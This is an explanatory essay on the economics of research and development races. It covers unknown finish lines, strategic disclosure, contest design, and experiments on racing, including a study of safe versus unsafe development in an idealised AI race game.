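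The calendar result depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that research keeps tripling every year. A laboratory that completed a steady 20 units a year would also have a 24% chance of finishing in the year after it reached 10 units, but only an 8% chance in the year after it reached 100. The second is that 1,000 units are certainly enough. If research kept tripling but the range extended to a million units, the chance per year would rise only from 9.5% at 10 units to 12% at 100. It would not rise at all under the heavy-tailed belief, which always gives an even chance of finishing before research doubles.

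A higher chance per year also does not by itself justify continued spending. If each unit costs $1 million, the year that starts at 10 units costs up to $20 million for a 24% chance. The year that starts at 100 units costs up to $200 million for a 48% chance, which is a fifth as much chance per dollar.

A small difference in the prize can determine whether the laboratory should continue. Ignoring discounting, a laboratory with a prize of $290 million should give up after about 157 units, because further units are no longer worth their cost. With a prize of $300 million, it should never give up, even if it needs all 1,000. The chance of finishing with each unit falls until about 368 units and then rises as the laboratory approaches the upper limit, and the larger prize is just enough to justify continuing through the units with low chances. Without a firm upper limit, the laboratory would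 have much less reason to continue.

### One finish line or two?

Suppose laboratories A and B share the log-uniform belief, A has completed 100 units without finishing, and B has completed 60. If both face the same finish line, A's failure shows that 100 units are not enough for B either. B must therefore spend $40 million on another 40 units before it has any chance of winning.

A will probably keep advancing while B does this. If both move at the same speed, B will only reach points that A has already tried, so B should quit at once. If B can work twice as fast, it will overtake A at 140 units, after spending $80 million. A has a 15% chance of finishing before then. Otherwise B will win, provided neither changes its speed.

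In the race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower can make the discovery at any moment, even while behind. If the rivals share a finish line and progress is reliable, a follower cannot win without first taking the lead.

Now suppose A and B use different methods, and the amount of work one method needs is independent of the amount the other needs. They have separate finish lines, so A's failures don't rule out an early finish for B. B's chance per unit is 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for A, because A has already tried the amounts between 60 and 100 and B has not. If both continue at the same speed, B wins 53% of the time, despite having made less progress.

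This result comes from the log-uniform belief. If each laboratory instead thought its own finish was equally likely to be anywhere up to 200 units, A's 100 units would have brought it much closer to success, and B would win only 36% of the time. With exponential beliefs, their chances would be equal. A lead in completed research is therefore worth most when the laboratories share a finish line. When each has its own, the value of a lead depends on what they believe about the distance to the finish.

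Even a follower with a good chance of winning may give up if the race is too expensive for two rivals, as in the earlier example of a one-month head start. That example is mathematically the same as a race in which each rival has its own unknown finish line.

Most research probably falls between these extremes. Two laboratories using different methods against the same disease may face some of the same obstacles, so one's failure should make the other somewhat more pessimistic without ruling out an early success.

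### How large a lead makes a follower quit?

In the calculations for a common finish line, a unit of spending is assumed always to produce a unit of progress. If progress depends partly on luck, a follower may hope to catch up without working faster than the leader.

Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, studied when followers give up under this kind of uncertainty. In their model, two firms gain experience by spending on research, and this experience makes them more likely to make the discovery. How quickly they gain experience depends partly on chance. If the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out if it falls significantly behind. If the firms differ in how much they value the invention or how efficiently they do research, the leader may drop out instead.

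This is less extreme than the result of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which even the smallest lead could make a rival quit. The earlier race with three breakthroughs can produce the same pattern. Suppose each firm must also pay $5 million a year to keep its laboratory open. A follower that is one breakthrough behind should stay. But when the leader needs only one more breakthrough and the follower still needs all three, the follower's best attempt to move up a stage is worth at most about $1.5 million a year, so it should close its laboratory.

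Lippman and McCardle's model is less useful for understanding races with an unknown finish line than the paper's title might suggest. Doraszelski classes it with the multi-stage races described earlier. By his classification, luck determines how long each stage takes, but firms know how many stages there are. A firm might therefore quit because it has fallen too far behind, but not because it has learned from a rival's failure that the finish is further away than it thought.

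### When rivals can skip each other's failures

B's compound was less potent than A's, so B had to cover the 40 units between them, and knowing that A's compound had failed did not make B's more potent. In other projects, a rival's failures can save a laboratory work. If A has tested a thousand chemicals and published the results, B can start with the next one.

In Matros and Smirnov's treasure hunt, two players search an island. At the start of each period, both see which parts either has already searched, and each decides how much of the rest to search. Neither can be ahead, because a failed search by either player reduces the remaining area for both. But if they cannot coordinate, they may search the same place at the same time. If both then find the treasure, it is destroyed. This assumption represents two firms that make the same discovery and compete away each other's profits.

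Suppose the treasure is worth $100 million and the island has 100 plots, which cost $500,000 each to search. If B chooses half the plots at random, each plot that A searches has a 1% chance of containing the treasure and an even chance that B is searching there too. Searching a plot is therefore worth $500,000 to A, the same as its cost. In equilibrium, each player searches 50 plots and spends $25 million for a 25% chance of finding the treasure alone, so neither expects a profit.

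The two players search 75 different plots between them. If the treasure is in one of the other 25, the search becomes much more promising, and each player searches about 22 of those plots. But there is now a 77% chance that both will find the treasure and destroy it, and their expected profit is still zero. The players search the remaining plots more intensively as the finish gets closer, and the duplication cancels the benefit of the better odds.

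If the players could agree to search different halves of the island in the first period, each would expect a profit of $25 million. Matros and Smirnov show that even partial coordination lets both players profit, provided the island isn't too large. They suggest that rivals could coordinate without an explicit agreement. Drug companies, for instance, announce clinical trials in broad terms, and rivals can get some idea of where a laboratory will look next from the experts it hires.

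Secrecy makes it harder to avoid duplication. Matros and Smirnov describe a 1997 model by Fershtman and Rubinstein in which two players search a set of boxes for a treasure and keep their findings private. A player may open boxes the rival has already found empty, and sometimes neither player opens the most promising box first. The players again expect no profit.

A rival's failure can also be directly encouraging. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) points out that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. Suppose two approaches are equally likely to be right, and the right one would succeed at a rate of 10% a month. If A tries one approach for a year and fails, B's belief in the other should rise from 50% to 77%.

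Chatterjee and Evans (2004) modeled such a race in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*. Two firms repeatedly choose between two projects, only one of which is right, and each sees the other's past choices. If the projects differ only in their probability of being right, the firms divide their work efficiently. If the projects also differ in some other way, such as cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. For example, Matros and Smirnov explain that when costs differ, firms in one equilibrium work on the more expensive project too often.

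Rivals can duplicate each other's work too little. Two laboratories working on the same project may finish it sooner than one, so it can be wasteful for one of them to choose a worse project just to avoid its rival.

### One breakthrough or two?

None of these models directly compares a race with an unknown finish line to the same race with a known one. One change to the earlier race with two breakthroughs allows that comparison. Suppose both firms think they are equally likely to need one breakthrough or two. The number is the same for both firms, and they learn it as soon as either makes the first breakthrough.

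As before, the prize is $1 billion. The firm that makes the first breakthrough has an even chance of winning the prize immediately, and otherwise becomes the leader, a position worth $531 million, so its breakthrough is worth $766 million on average. The other firm has an even chance of getting nothing, and otherwise becomes the follower, a position worth $55 million, so its average is $27 million. With these averages as the winner's and loser's payoffs, the formula for a two-firm race gives an initial effort of 0.523.

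The firms would choose an effort of 0.696 if they knew one breakthrough was enough and 0.352 if they knew they needed two. The average of these, 0.524, is almost the same as their average effort when they don't know how many they need.

The two figures in the example differ slightly because of discounting. Without discounting, each firm's effort in this model would be exactly two-thirds of the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs. Effort based on the average payoffs would then equal the average of the efforts, so uncertainty would make no difference.

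Hussain found a similar result for a discovery that may be impossible. In that model, each firm's effort equals the effort it would choose if it knew the discovery was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. This is also an average of the efforts in the known cases, since a firm that knew the discovery was impossible would make no effort.

Both models assume that doubling effort quadruples its cost. If it multiplied the cost by eight, and the firms didn't discount the future, not knowing the number would slightly raise their initial effort in the one-or-two example, from an average of 0.665 to 0.674. If costs rose less steeply than in the original example, not knowing would lower average effort. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how steeply costs rise.

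Not knowing how many breakthroughs they need has a much larger effect on when the firms work hard. If one breakthrough is enough, the firms work less hard than they would if they knew, and the discovery takes 11 months on average instead of 9. If they need two, they work harder at the start than they would if they knew, and the first breakthrough takes 11 months instead of 17.

Not knowing how much progress is needed also changes how the leader responds to its own success. When everyone knows that the race has two stages, the leader raises its effort after the first breakthrough, from 0.35 to 0.47. When nobody knows, the leader lowers its effort from 0.52 to 0.47, because it has learned that it hasn't won. The follower slows down to 0.25 in both cases. With an unknown finish line, both firms therefore cut their effort when they learn that the race is longer than they had hoped, which an observer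 could mistake for a loss of interest in the prize.

The follower slows down so much partly because both firms face the same finish line. Once the leader's breakthrough has proved insufficient, the follower knows that its own first breakthrough can't win either. If the firms instead used unrelated methods, each with an even chance of needing only one breakthrough, the follower could still win with its next success.

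| Position | Effort with a common finish line | Effort with separate finish lines |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm at the start | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Leader, after learning that it needs a second breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Follower | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Each firm, if both need a second breakthrough | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The firms work less hard at the start when they have separate finish lines, because falling behind does less damage. After the first breakthrough, the follower works almost twice as hard as it would with a common finish line, and the leader also works harder because its rival could win at any moment. The follower wins 34% of the time, compared with 17% when the finish line is common.

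## Does a competitor gain by revealing how far it has got?

In most of the races described so far, rivals either see each other's progress automatically or never see it, but real competitors can often choose whether to reveal theirs. Andrew Wiles kept his work on Fermat's Last Theorem secret for years and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, contrast him with another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, who invited anyone to help solve an open problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people posted more than 800 comments, discarded the ideas that failed and solved the problem.

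### Three effects of an announcement

A laboratory that announces partial progress may discourage a rival, which learns that it is behind. It may also encourage the rival by showing that the project is feasible, the good news that Choi described. Finally, it may give the rival knowledge that saves it from repeating the work.

In the earlier drug example, winning takes two breakthroughs, the prize is $1 billion and research costs $20 million a month. Suppose laboratory B has secretly made the first breakthrough. Its position is worth $800 million if laboratory A quits, $600 million if A stays and has to make both breakthroughs itself, and $400 million if A learns B's method and catches up.

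If A doubts that the drug is feasible and is about to quit, B should keep its progress secret. Announcing it would persuade A to stay, which would cost B $200 million, and publishing the method would cost B another $200 million.

With a prize of $590 million, B should announce its success instead. As before, A would quit if it knew it was behind, which would make B's position worth $390 million, compared with $293 million if A carried on to the end. But B gains only if it can prove its success without giving away the method. A company can sometimes do this by demonstrating a prototype, but not by filing a patent, because a patent has to describe the invention.

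### Reveal early, conceal late

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, studied a race in which disclosure gives the rival everything it needs to catch up. Two firms must first invent something new, such as an engine for a fighter jet, and then turn it into a finished product. The invention may be impossible, but once it exists, developing it into a product is certainly feasible. The firms pay for research only in the first stage, and neither can see whether the other has quit.

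A firm that solves the first stage can disclose its solution and collect a reward, after which both firms can work on the product. If the rival had secretly solved the first stage too, the firms split the reward. The firm can instead keep its solution secret and start on the product alone.

Song and Zhao proved that this race has only one symmetric equilibrium. In it, each firm discloses a solution it finds early, conceals one it finds later, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain date.

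In the paper's numerical example, with units added here, the invention earns $100 million and the product $20 million. Research costs each firm $80 million a year, and the firms are initially 80% sure that the invention is possible. If it is, each firm takes a year on average to find it. The product takes each firm another two years on average.

A firm that discloses its invention collects $100 million and has an even chance of winning the other $20 million, so it expects $110 million. If it conceals the invention and the rival never catches up, it gets the full $120 million. If the rival catches up, each firm expects $60 million. Compared with disclosing, the firm therefore gains $10 million or loses $50 million by concealing, so it should conceal only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of catching up.

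Early in the race, the rival's chance is higher than that because it still has plenty of time. Its chance is lower close to the date when it will give up, and a disclosure then would keep it in the race when it was about to leave. The firms in this example disclose inventions made in the first five weeks, conceal those made in the next ten, and quit after about 15 weeks.

If the product were worth more than $200 million, the firms would conceal an invention whenever they made it. In general, firms disclose an invention only if its reward times its hazard rate exceeds the product's reward times the product's hazard rate. Firms are therefore more likely to publish when partial results earn substantial rewards of their own.

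A late success therefore can't encourage the rival, as it could in Choi's model, because the successful firm hides it.

Secrecy also changes how long the firms keep trying. Each firm becomes pessimistic about the project more slowly, because it no longer knows that its rival has failed. But it also worries that the rival has already succeeded, in which case its own success would earn only half as much. In the example, this worry matters more, so the two firms do a combined 0.59 years of research before giving up, compared with 0.69 years for a firm with no rival. The chance that anyone makes the invention is 36% with two firms and 40% with one.

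If research cost $20 million a year, two firms would do slightly more research than one. Song and Zhao found that a single firm is more likely to succeed than two when research costs more than the hazard rate multiplied by half the total reward. In this example, that threshold is $60 million a year. The comparison leaves out speed and the cost of research. Two firms would still tend to make the invention sooner, so the result supports a single contractor less strongly if time is short.

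### When to patent a secret breakthrough

Song and Zhao's firms wait because their rivals may quit. A firm may also wait because its breakthrough gains value as the firm develops it. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models firms that make breakthroughs by chance and in secret. After a breakthrough, the invention's value grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to patent ends the race, but its patent reveals the technology to future competitors.

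Suppose an invention is worth $100 million if the firm patents it today and $110 million if it patents it next month. By waiting, the firm gains $10 million if no rival files first and loses $100 million if one does. It should therefore patent now if the chance of a rival filing within the month is more than about 9%.

When a rival files first, society loses less than the beaten firm does, because society still gets an invention. Firms may therefore patent too early from society's point of view, before they have developed their inventions properly. Hopenhayn and Squintani call this pressure to file early *fear of pre-emption*. They suggest it probably became stronger in the United States in 2013, when patents began to go to the first firm to file instead of the first to invent.

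Other forces delay patents. A firm that waits ignores the money its rivals are spending on the same problem. It also ignores the benefit to firms that could build on its invention, especially if it doesn't expect to compete in the next race. Firms tend to patent too early when they have many competitors and expect to stay in the industry, and too late when they have few and are likely to leave.

Hopenhayn and Squintani studied American seed breeding in the late 1980s using a version of the model with an endless series of races. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took. Weakening patents until only two of the four competing firms could make a profit would have raised welfare by 46%. Almost all of this gain came from having fewer competitors, since weaker patents raised welfare by only 5% when the number of firms stayed the same. The researchers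 couldn't observe how fast a seed's value grows during development, so they chose growth rates that fitted the industry's research times and returns. They report that changing the model's parameters had little effect on the results.

Fear of being second can also make firms act before they know whether a technology works. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two firms can pay for more evidence before deciding whether to start production, and neither sees what the other learns or does. If both are fairly optimistic at the start, there is an equilibrium in which each immediately decides at random whether to start production, without gathering evidence. This equilibrium exists even when evidence is free, because a firm that stops to gather it may lose its chance to be first.

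### Why rivals hide dead ends

A failed project can also give a laboratory valuable information. In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms start on a risky project that will eventually produce either a valuable discovery or proof that the project is a dead end. They can switch to a safe project that is certain to work but worth less. Only the first firm to complete a project earns anything from it. Successes are public, but neither firm can see the other's dead ends or which project it is working on.

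A firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe project without telling its rival. While the rival wastes time on the dead end, the firm has the safe project to itself. If the safe project were worth nothing, the firm would have no reason to hide what it found.

This secrecy causes two kinds of waste. One firm may continue with a project that the other has already found to be a dead end. It may also give up on a good project because it misreads the other's silence.

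Akcigit and Liu illustrated both with figures roughly based on the drug industry. The risky drug has a one-in-six chance of being good and would then be worth $1.4 billion, while the safe one is worth $87 million. The faster firm gets a result at a rate of 6.5% a month and the slower firm at 2.6%. After three years with no news, the slower firm should think there is a 66% chance that its rival has found a dead end and moved on. The slower firm's estimate of the chance that the risky drug is good falls from 17% to 6%, and it switches to the safe project. The faster firm learns less from the slower firm's silence and never switches without a result of its own.

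If the firms had to publish dead ends, the same silence would mean only that neither had a result yet. Both would still put the chance of a good drug at 17% and would continue. In Akcigit and Liu's simulation, sharing dead ends reduces the average research needed for each successful risky drug from 14.9 firm-years to 11, and its cost from $499 million to $382 million. Most of the firms' losses come from duplicated work, but abandoned projects would matter more if the calculation included patients.

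Payments could persuade the firms to share their dead ends. Suppose the safe project is worth $10 million more than the expected cost of completing it. Akcigit and Liu calculate that the firms would report dead ends immediately if the faster firm paid $4.7 million for the slower firm's report and the slower firm paid $1.8 million for the faster firm's. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor to the safe project. The arrangement would recover about $22 million in expected value for the two firms. The payments can be small because a firm that reports a dead end gives up only its head start on the less valuable project.

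Firms would struggle to make such a trade by themselves. A buyer can't judge a secret's value until it hears the secret, and then it has no reason to pay. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator that holds deposits from both firms. The mediator would need to know a lot about the firms' prospects, and the firms would have to be able to prove that a project was a dead end. Akcigit and Liu don't claim that the scheme is practical. Funders can sometimes insist on openness instead. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, scientists who refused to share their human genome data would receive no grant money.

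### What should the organizer of a contest publish?

The organizer of an innovation contest can decide what competitors learn about each other and how to divide the prize. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) asked in *Contests for Experimentation* which combination of disclosure and prize-sharing rules gives the best chance of a discovery that may be impossible. In their model, the organizer sees every success but needs only one.

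The obvious design is to announce a success immediately and give the winner the whole prize. Halac and colleagues proved that changing only one of these rules never helps, though changing both can. If the organizer hides successes but still gives the first winner everything, competitors worry that someone has already won. If it announces successes but shares the prize, a laboratory may keep working for its share after the organizer has what it needs.

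The next table returns to the drug that needs a single breakthrough, with two laboratories, the same odds and costs as before, and a total prize of $1 billion.

| Contest | Months each laboratory tries before giving up | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Announce success, winner takes all | 6.9 | 37.5% |
| Hide success, winner takes all | 5.8 | 34% |
| Hide success, share the prize equally | 9.2 | 42% |

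The public contest works like the earlier race, in which both laboratories quit when their belief that the drug is feasible falls to 20%. In the hidden contest with a shared prize, a laboratory that has failed for 9.2 months still thinks there is a 29% chance that the drug is feasible. If it succeeds, it will get 70% of the prize on average, because the other laboratory may not succeed. It is therefore willing to work longer. The organizer's better odds come partly at the laboratories' expense, since one may keep working after the other has made the discovery.

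Hiding and sharing works in this example because a laboratory that knew the drug was feasible would be willing to work for half the prize. It wouldn't be if research cost $60 million a month. At that cost, if the laboratories were initially 80% sure of success, the public contest would have a 50% chance of producing the discovery and the hidden one only 45%. Song and Zhao's comparison between one firm and two depends on the same calculation.

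Halac and colleagues also found that the public winner-take-all contest is best if everyone knows the discovery is feasible, or if the competitors' methods differ so much that one's failure is no evidence about another's chances. Secrecy helps in their model by keeping discouraging news about feasibility from spreading, so it has no benefit when there is no such news.

In contests with several stages, the organizer can also share good news by announcing that a competitor has completed a stage. The Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the company's film recommendations, also had a progress prize for a 1% improvement. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models a contest with two stages, the first of which may be impossible. Announcing that a competitor has completed the first stage shows the others that it is feasible but not how to do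 it, so they must still complete it themselves.

Bimpikis and colleagues compared a contest that has a live leaderboard with one that announces only the final winner. If both have the same expected budget, and the leaderboard contest's final prize is large enough to keep a follower in the race, the contest without a leaderboard is more likely to produce the innovation, because competitors lose hope more slowly. But it takes longer on average when it succeeds, because one competitor may quit without knowing that the other has completed the first stage. A patient organizer should therefore prefer secrecy, and an impatient one may prefer the leaderboard. If the final prize is too small, a leaderboard announcement makes the follower quit, because being behind discourages it more than the news about feasibility encourages it.

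A "silent period" combines some advantages of both designs. The organizer publishes nothing until just before competitors would give up, then reveals whether anyone has completed the first stage. Both competitors continue if someone has and quit if nobody has. With the same expected budget and a final prize large enough to keep a follower working, a well-timed silent period always does better than the leaderboard. It also does better than announcing only the winner if the second stage takes much longer than the first and competitors start with serious doubts about feasibility.

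These designs work mainly by influencing followers, but an announcement can also prompt a leader to work. In *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025), the leader needs one more breakthrough before a deadline and the follower, or "chaser", needs two. Everyone knows that both breakthroughs are feasible. The leader is *present-biased*, meaning it gives too much weight to immediate costs and so tends to put off work. Chen and Liu give the example of a supervisor who hires a new research assistant to compete with a procrastinating PhD student.

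If the organizer announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader starts work sooner, which makes the breakthrough less valuable to the chaser. Chen and Liu found that the chaser therefore keeps working at least as long when the organizer hides the breakthrough as when it announces it. The effect of secrecy on the leader is less clear, because a leader that hears nothing may start early in case the chaser has made a breakthrough. In their computed examples, announcing the breakthrough gets the leader working sooner as long as the deadline isn't too close. The organizer may therefore have to choose between getting the leader to start sooner and keeping the chaser in the race longer.

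Silence can be useful even when everyone knows the project is feasible. Chen and Liu describe a 2024 model by Khorasani and colleagues in which the best contest begins with a period of silence and a gradually rising prize. The organizer then announces progress only with some probability.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose an outsider watching the race for the drug that takes two breakthroughs initially thinks there is an even chance that the drug is feasible. Both laboratories work for a year and announce nothing.

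The outsider needs to know what the laboratories would have announced before drawing any conclusion from their silence. If they would have announced a first breakthrough immediately, the outsider can be sure that neither has made one, and should put the chance that the drug is feasible at 8%. If they would have announced only a finished drug, the outsider should put that chance at 31%, and the chance that at least one laboratory is hiding a first breakthrough at 24%.

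The meaning of a firm's silence can depend as much on the date as on its disclosure policy. In Song and Zhao's example, five weeks of silence mean that neither firm has made the invention, because a successful firm would have disclosed it. By the time the firms are due to quit, ten weeks later, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them has made it in secret. Silence after that could mean that both firms have given up, or that one is secretly working on the product.

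In Akcigit and Liu's model, a silent firm may also have found a dead end and moved to a different project. Hidden breakthroughs and hidden dead ends have opposite implications for feasibility, but a firm is more likely to hide either when it gains from keeping its rival uninformed. An observer can look at whether partial results bring rewards of their own, whether disclosure would help rivals catch up, and whether those rivals seem close to quitting. A laboratory that has always published its partial results and suddenly stops is more likely to have something to hide than one that has never published any, although it may have run out of results.

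## Do real people and firms race as the models predict?

Company records rarely show how close a firm thought it was to a discovery, or how far behind it thought its rival was. Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying volunteers to race for small prizes. The experimenters set the prize, the cost of effort and the distance to the finish, explain the rules to the players, and record every decision.

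### Leaders, followers and ties

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*. Progress depended partly on luck, and players could change their investment during the race. The model predicts that players who are level invest more as they near the finish, that leaders invest more than followers, and that a widening gap leaves the leader with almost no competition.

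Only the first prediction held, and even that may have had little to do with being level, because players generally invested more the further they had got. Zizzo did not explain this pattern. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap grew.

Kassab and Xie got results much closer to the theory, using a race without luck. Their race was a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race with delayed information, in which each player sees a rival's move only after making their own. Each of the 94 players took part in ten races. The first to reach 16 points won C$5. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players bought points, each received an extra one free, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

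In equilibrium, level players both buy two points a round. A follower two or more points behind buys nothing, and the leader carries on at one point a round. The players' average investment had the right order, with level players investing most and followers least. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But many followers kept trying when the theory said they should stop:

| Points behind or ahead | Followers who bought nothing | Followers who bought two points | Leaders who bought two points |
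|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Once the gap was five points or more, followers bought nothing 94% of the time. So real players do get discouraged, but gradually. This is closer to Lippman and McCardle's model, in which a follower quits once it is significantly behind, than to models in which a tiny lead decides the race.

In races with an unequal start, the extra competition cost the players between 6% and 20% of the joint payoff they could have earned, while the predicted loss was zero. In races with an equal start, players lost 27% when the finish was far away and 14% when it was near, less than the predicted 38% and 17%. In some of these races, the loss was smaller than expected because one player fell behind.

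Players came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, which suggests that they were learning. A firm may take part in only a few major research races, so inexperienced players may be the better guide to how firms behave.

Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they received the free point. The researchers interpret this as evidence that learning from a rival encourages investment. But a player receives the free point only if both players have invested, so some players may have been responding to their rival's investment rather than to the free point.

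Luck may help to explain why followers were less discouraged in Zizzo's experiment, since a player who is unlucky in one round may be lucky in the next, but Harris and Vickers's model already allows for this. Followers may also have been less discouraged because choosing the wrong level of effort often costs little. In the earlier race with two breakthroughs, the follower's best effort is 0.25 and the leader's is 0.47. If the follower worked as hard as the leader until it caught up, its expected profit would fall by about 2% of the prize. That is $23 million if the prize is a billion dollars, but only 12 cents if it is $5. An experiment with small prizes could therefore miss a difference that matters to a large company.

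### Contests without a fixed finish

For many firms, each success is followed by another race. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment on such races, with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader, in which case total research falls. The players' strategies changed much less than the theory predicted, and a leader became entrenched in most versions of the experiment.

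Breitmoser and colleagues explain this using *quantal response*, which assumes that people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones and expect others to do the same. In one common version, a player who picks the worse of two options 5% of the time when the mistake costs a dollar will pick it 43% of the time when it costs 10 cents. A small change in the setup can switch which of two nearly equal options is better. Perfectly rational players would all switch, but the average behavior of real players would hardly change.

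Investment was highest when rivals were close, as most of the models predict. However, in a 2008 version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues concluded that this had little to do with rivalry and that quantal response could explain it. This pattern is therefore only weak evidence that players reason as the theory assumes.

Other experiments suggest that an early advantage tends to last. In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) gave some players lower production costs than others and let everyone pay to reduce their costs further. The players who started with lower costs invested more. Players also invested more than the equilibrium amount, which strengthened the tendency toward dominance. Budd, Harris and Vickers's model allows the gap between two firms to grow or shrink, and in this experiment it tended to grow.

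*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) varied how strongly firms competed in the product market. According to Kassab and Xie, more competition led level rivals to invest more in research and followers to invest less. They also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

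Deck and Sheremeta (2018) tested another contest without a fixed length in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*. Players often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Their bids also tended to rise as the contest went on, contrary to the theory.

Underbidding in the first battle and overbidding in later ones may be connected. In Konrad and Kovenock's example, the loser of the first battle gives up, so the winner can expect to take the prize without spending more. If players expect the loser to keep fighting, winning the first battle is worth less to them, and they should bid less for it. Some overbidding in later battles is also unsurprising, because a player who should bid nothing can only err by bidding too much.

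Deck and Sheremeta also compared three changes that should have reduced bids equally. In Konrad and Kovenock's example, the two players together spend an average of 0.81 on the first battle. A 10% smaller prize would reduce this to 0.73. So would raising the lead needed to win from two battles to three, or making the players impatient enough to value money a year away at 85% of its value today instead of 90%. In the experiment, the larger lead reduced bids more than either of the other changes, perhaps because people find it easier to see that a contest has become longer than to work out what a delayed prize is worth.

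### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

A competitor may speed up by taking more risks as well as by spending more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this risk-taking in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced the company by one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

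A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance. Losers faced no such risk and kept their earnings from each round.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average under the rules, and each player makes the same choice every time. A player's expected points are then:

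| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, the player does better by matching the rival.

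Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe development, but it didn't. They later added the 10% version, where players chose unsafe development more often than in the other two.

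The study's main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the rival had just done so. The odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled in a regression that also allowed for the player's own last move and position in the race. The link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance.

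The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the four main regressions that included a player's position found a significant link between being behind and choosing unsafe development, and it was barely significant (p = 0.048). This result applied when both players had just chosen safe development. Each extra step of lead was then associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. In the estimates for players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were instead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not show that one move caused the next.

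The game's rules make fear of falling behind hard to measure, because when the maximum risk is 90%, a player can expect more points from losing narrowly than from tying. Against a rival that always chooses unsafe development, a player who chooses safe development once and then copies the rival finishes just behind after nine rounds and keeps 16.6 points for certain. A player who always chooses unsafe development ties with the rival but expects only about 7 points.

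The experiment measures how willing people are to take risks, not how much they spend on research. Going faster cost players nothing at the time and even earned them more.

The players also didn't know which round would be the last. They played at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last, however far anyone had advanced. A player could get ahead by going faster but could not make the race end sooner. Neither this experiment nor the others described here had an unknown finish line, so they can't show how people respond to one.

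In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models as players and found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond very differently to a rival's moves. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, and changing the required answer format could change their later choices. Their play is therefore poor evidence of how people would behave or how safe the models are in other settings.

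### What company records can show

Firms have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, but outsiders know much less about races between firms. Belleflamme considers it hard to tell whether patent-race models contradict the facts.

Even finding the races is difficult. A researcher writing for IPWatchdog claims that he and Jeffrey Kuhn created the first way to identify patent races. Filing dates are also more likely to reveal close races, such as the one between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for patents on the telephone on the same day, than one-sided ones. If a follower gives up early, as many of the models predict, it may never file for a patent, and the winner will seem to have had no rival.

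Firms that appear to be racing may just be responding to the same opportunity. A scientific advance can make a whole class of drugs more promising, so that several companies raise their spending at once without paying attention to one another. Studies of a single industry, such as Cockburn and Henderson (1994) on drug companies or Lerner (1997) on disk-drive makers, have to separate rivalry from these shared opportunities.

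Spending is also hard to interpret without knowing what the firm believed. As in the earlier examples, a leader may spend more after its first breakthrough if it always knew that it needed two, but less if it had hoped that one would be enough. Published accounts that combine many projects in a single research budget make this harder.

Celera started the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the public project. Doraszelski argues that existing models cannot explain this win, because in their multi-stage races the follower gives way to the leader. But a follower that works less hard can still win by luck, as it does 17% of the time in the race with two breakthroughs, so one such win is little evidence against the models.

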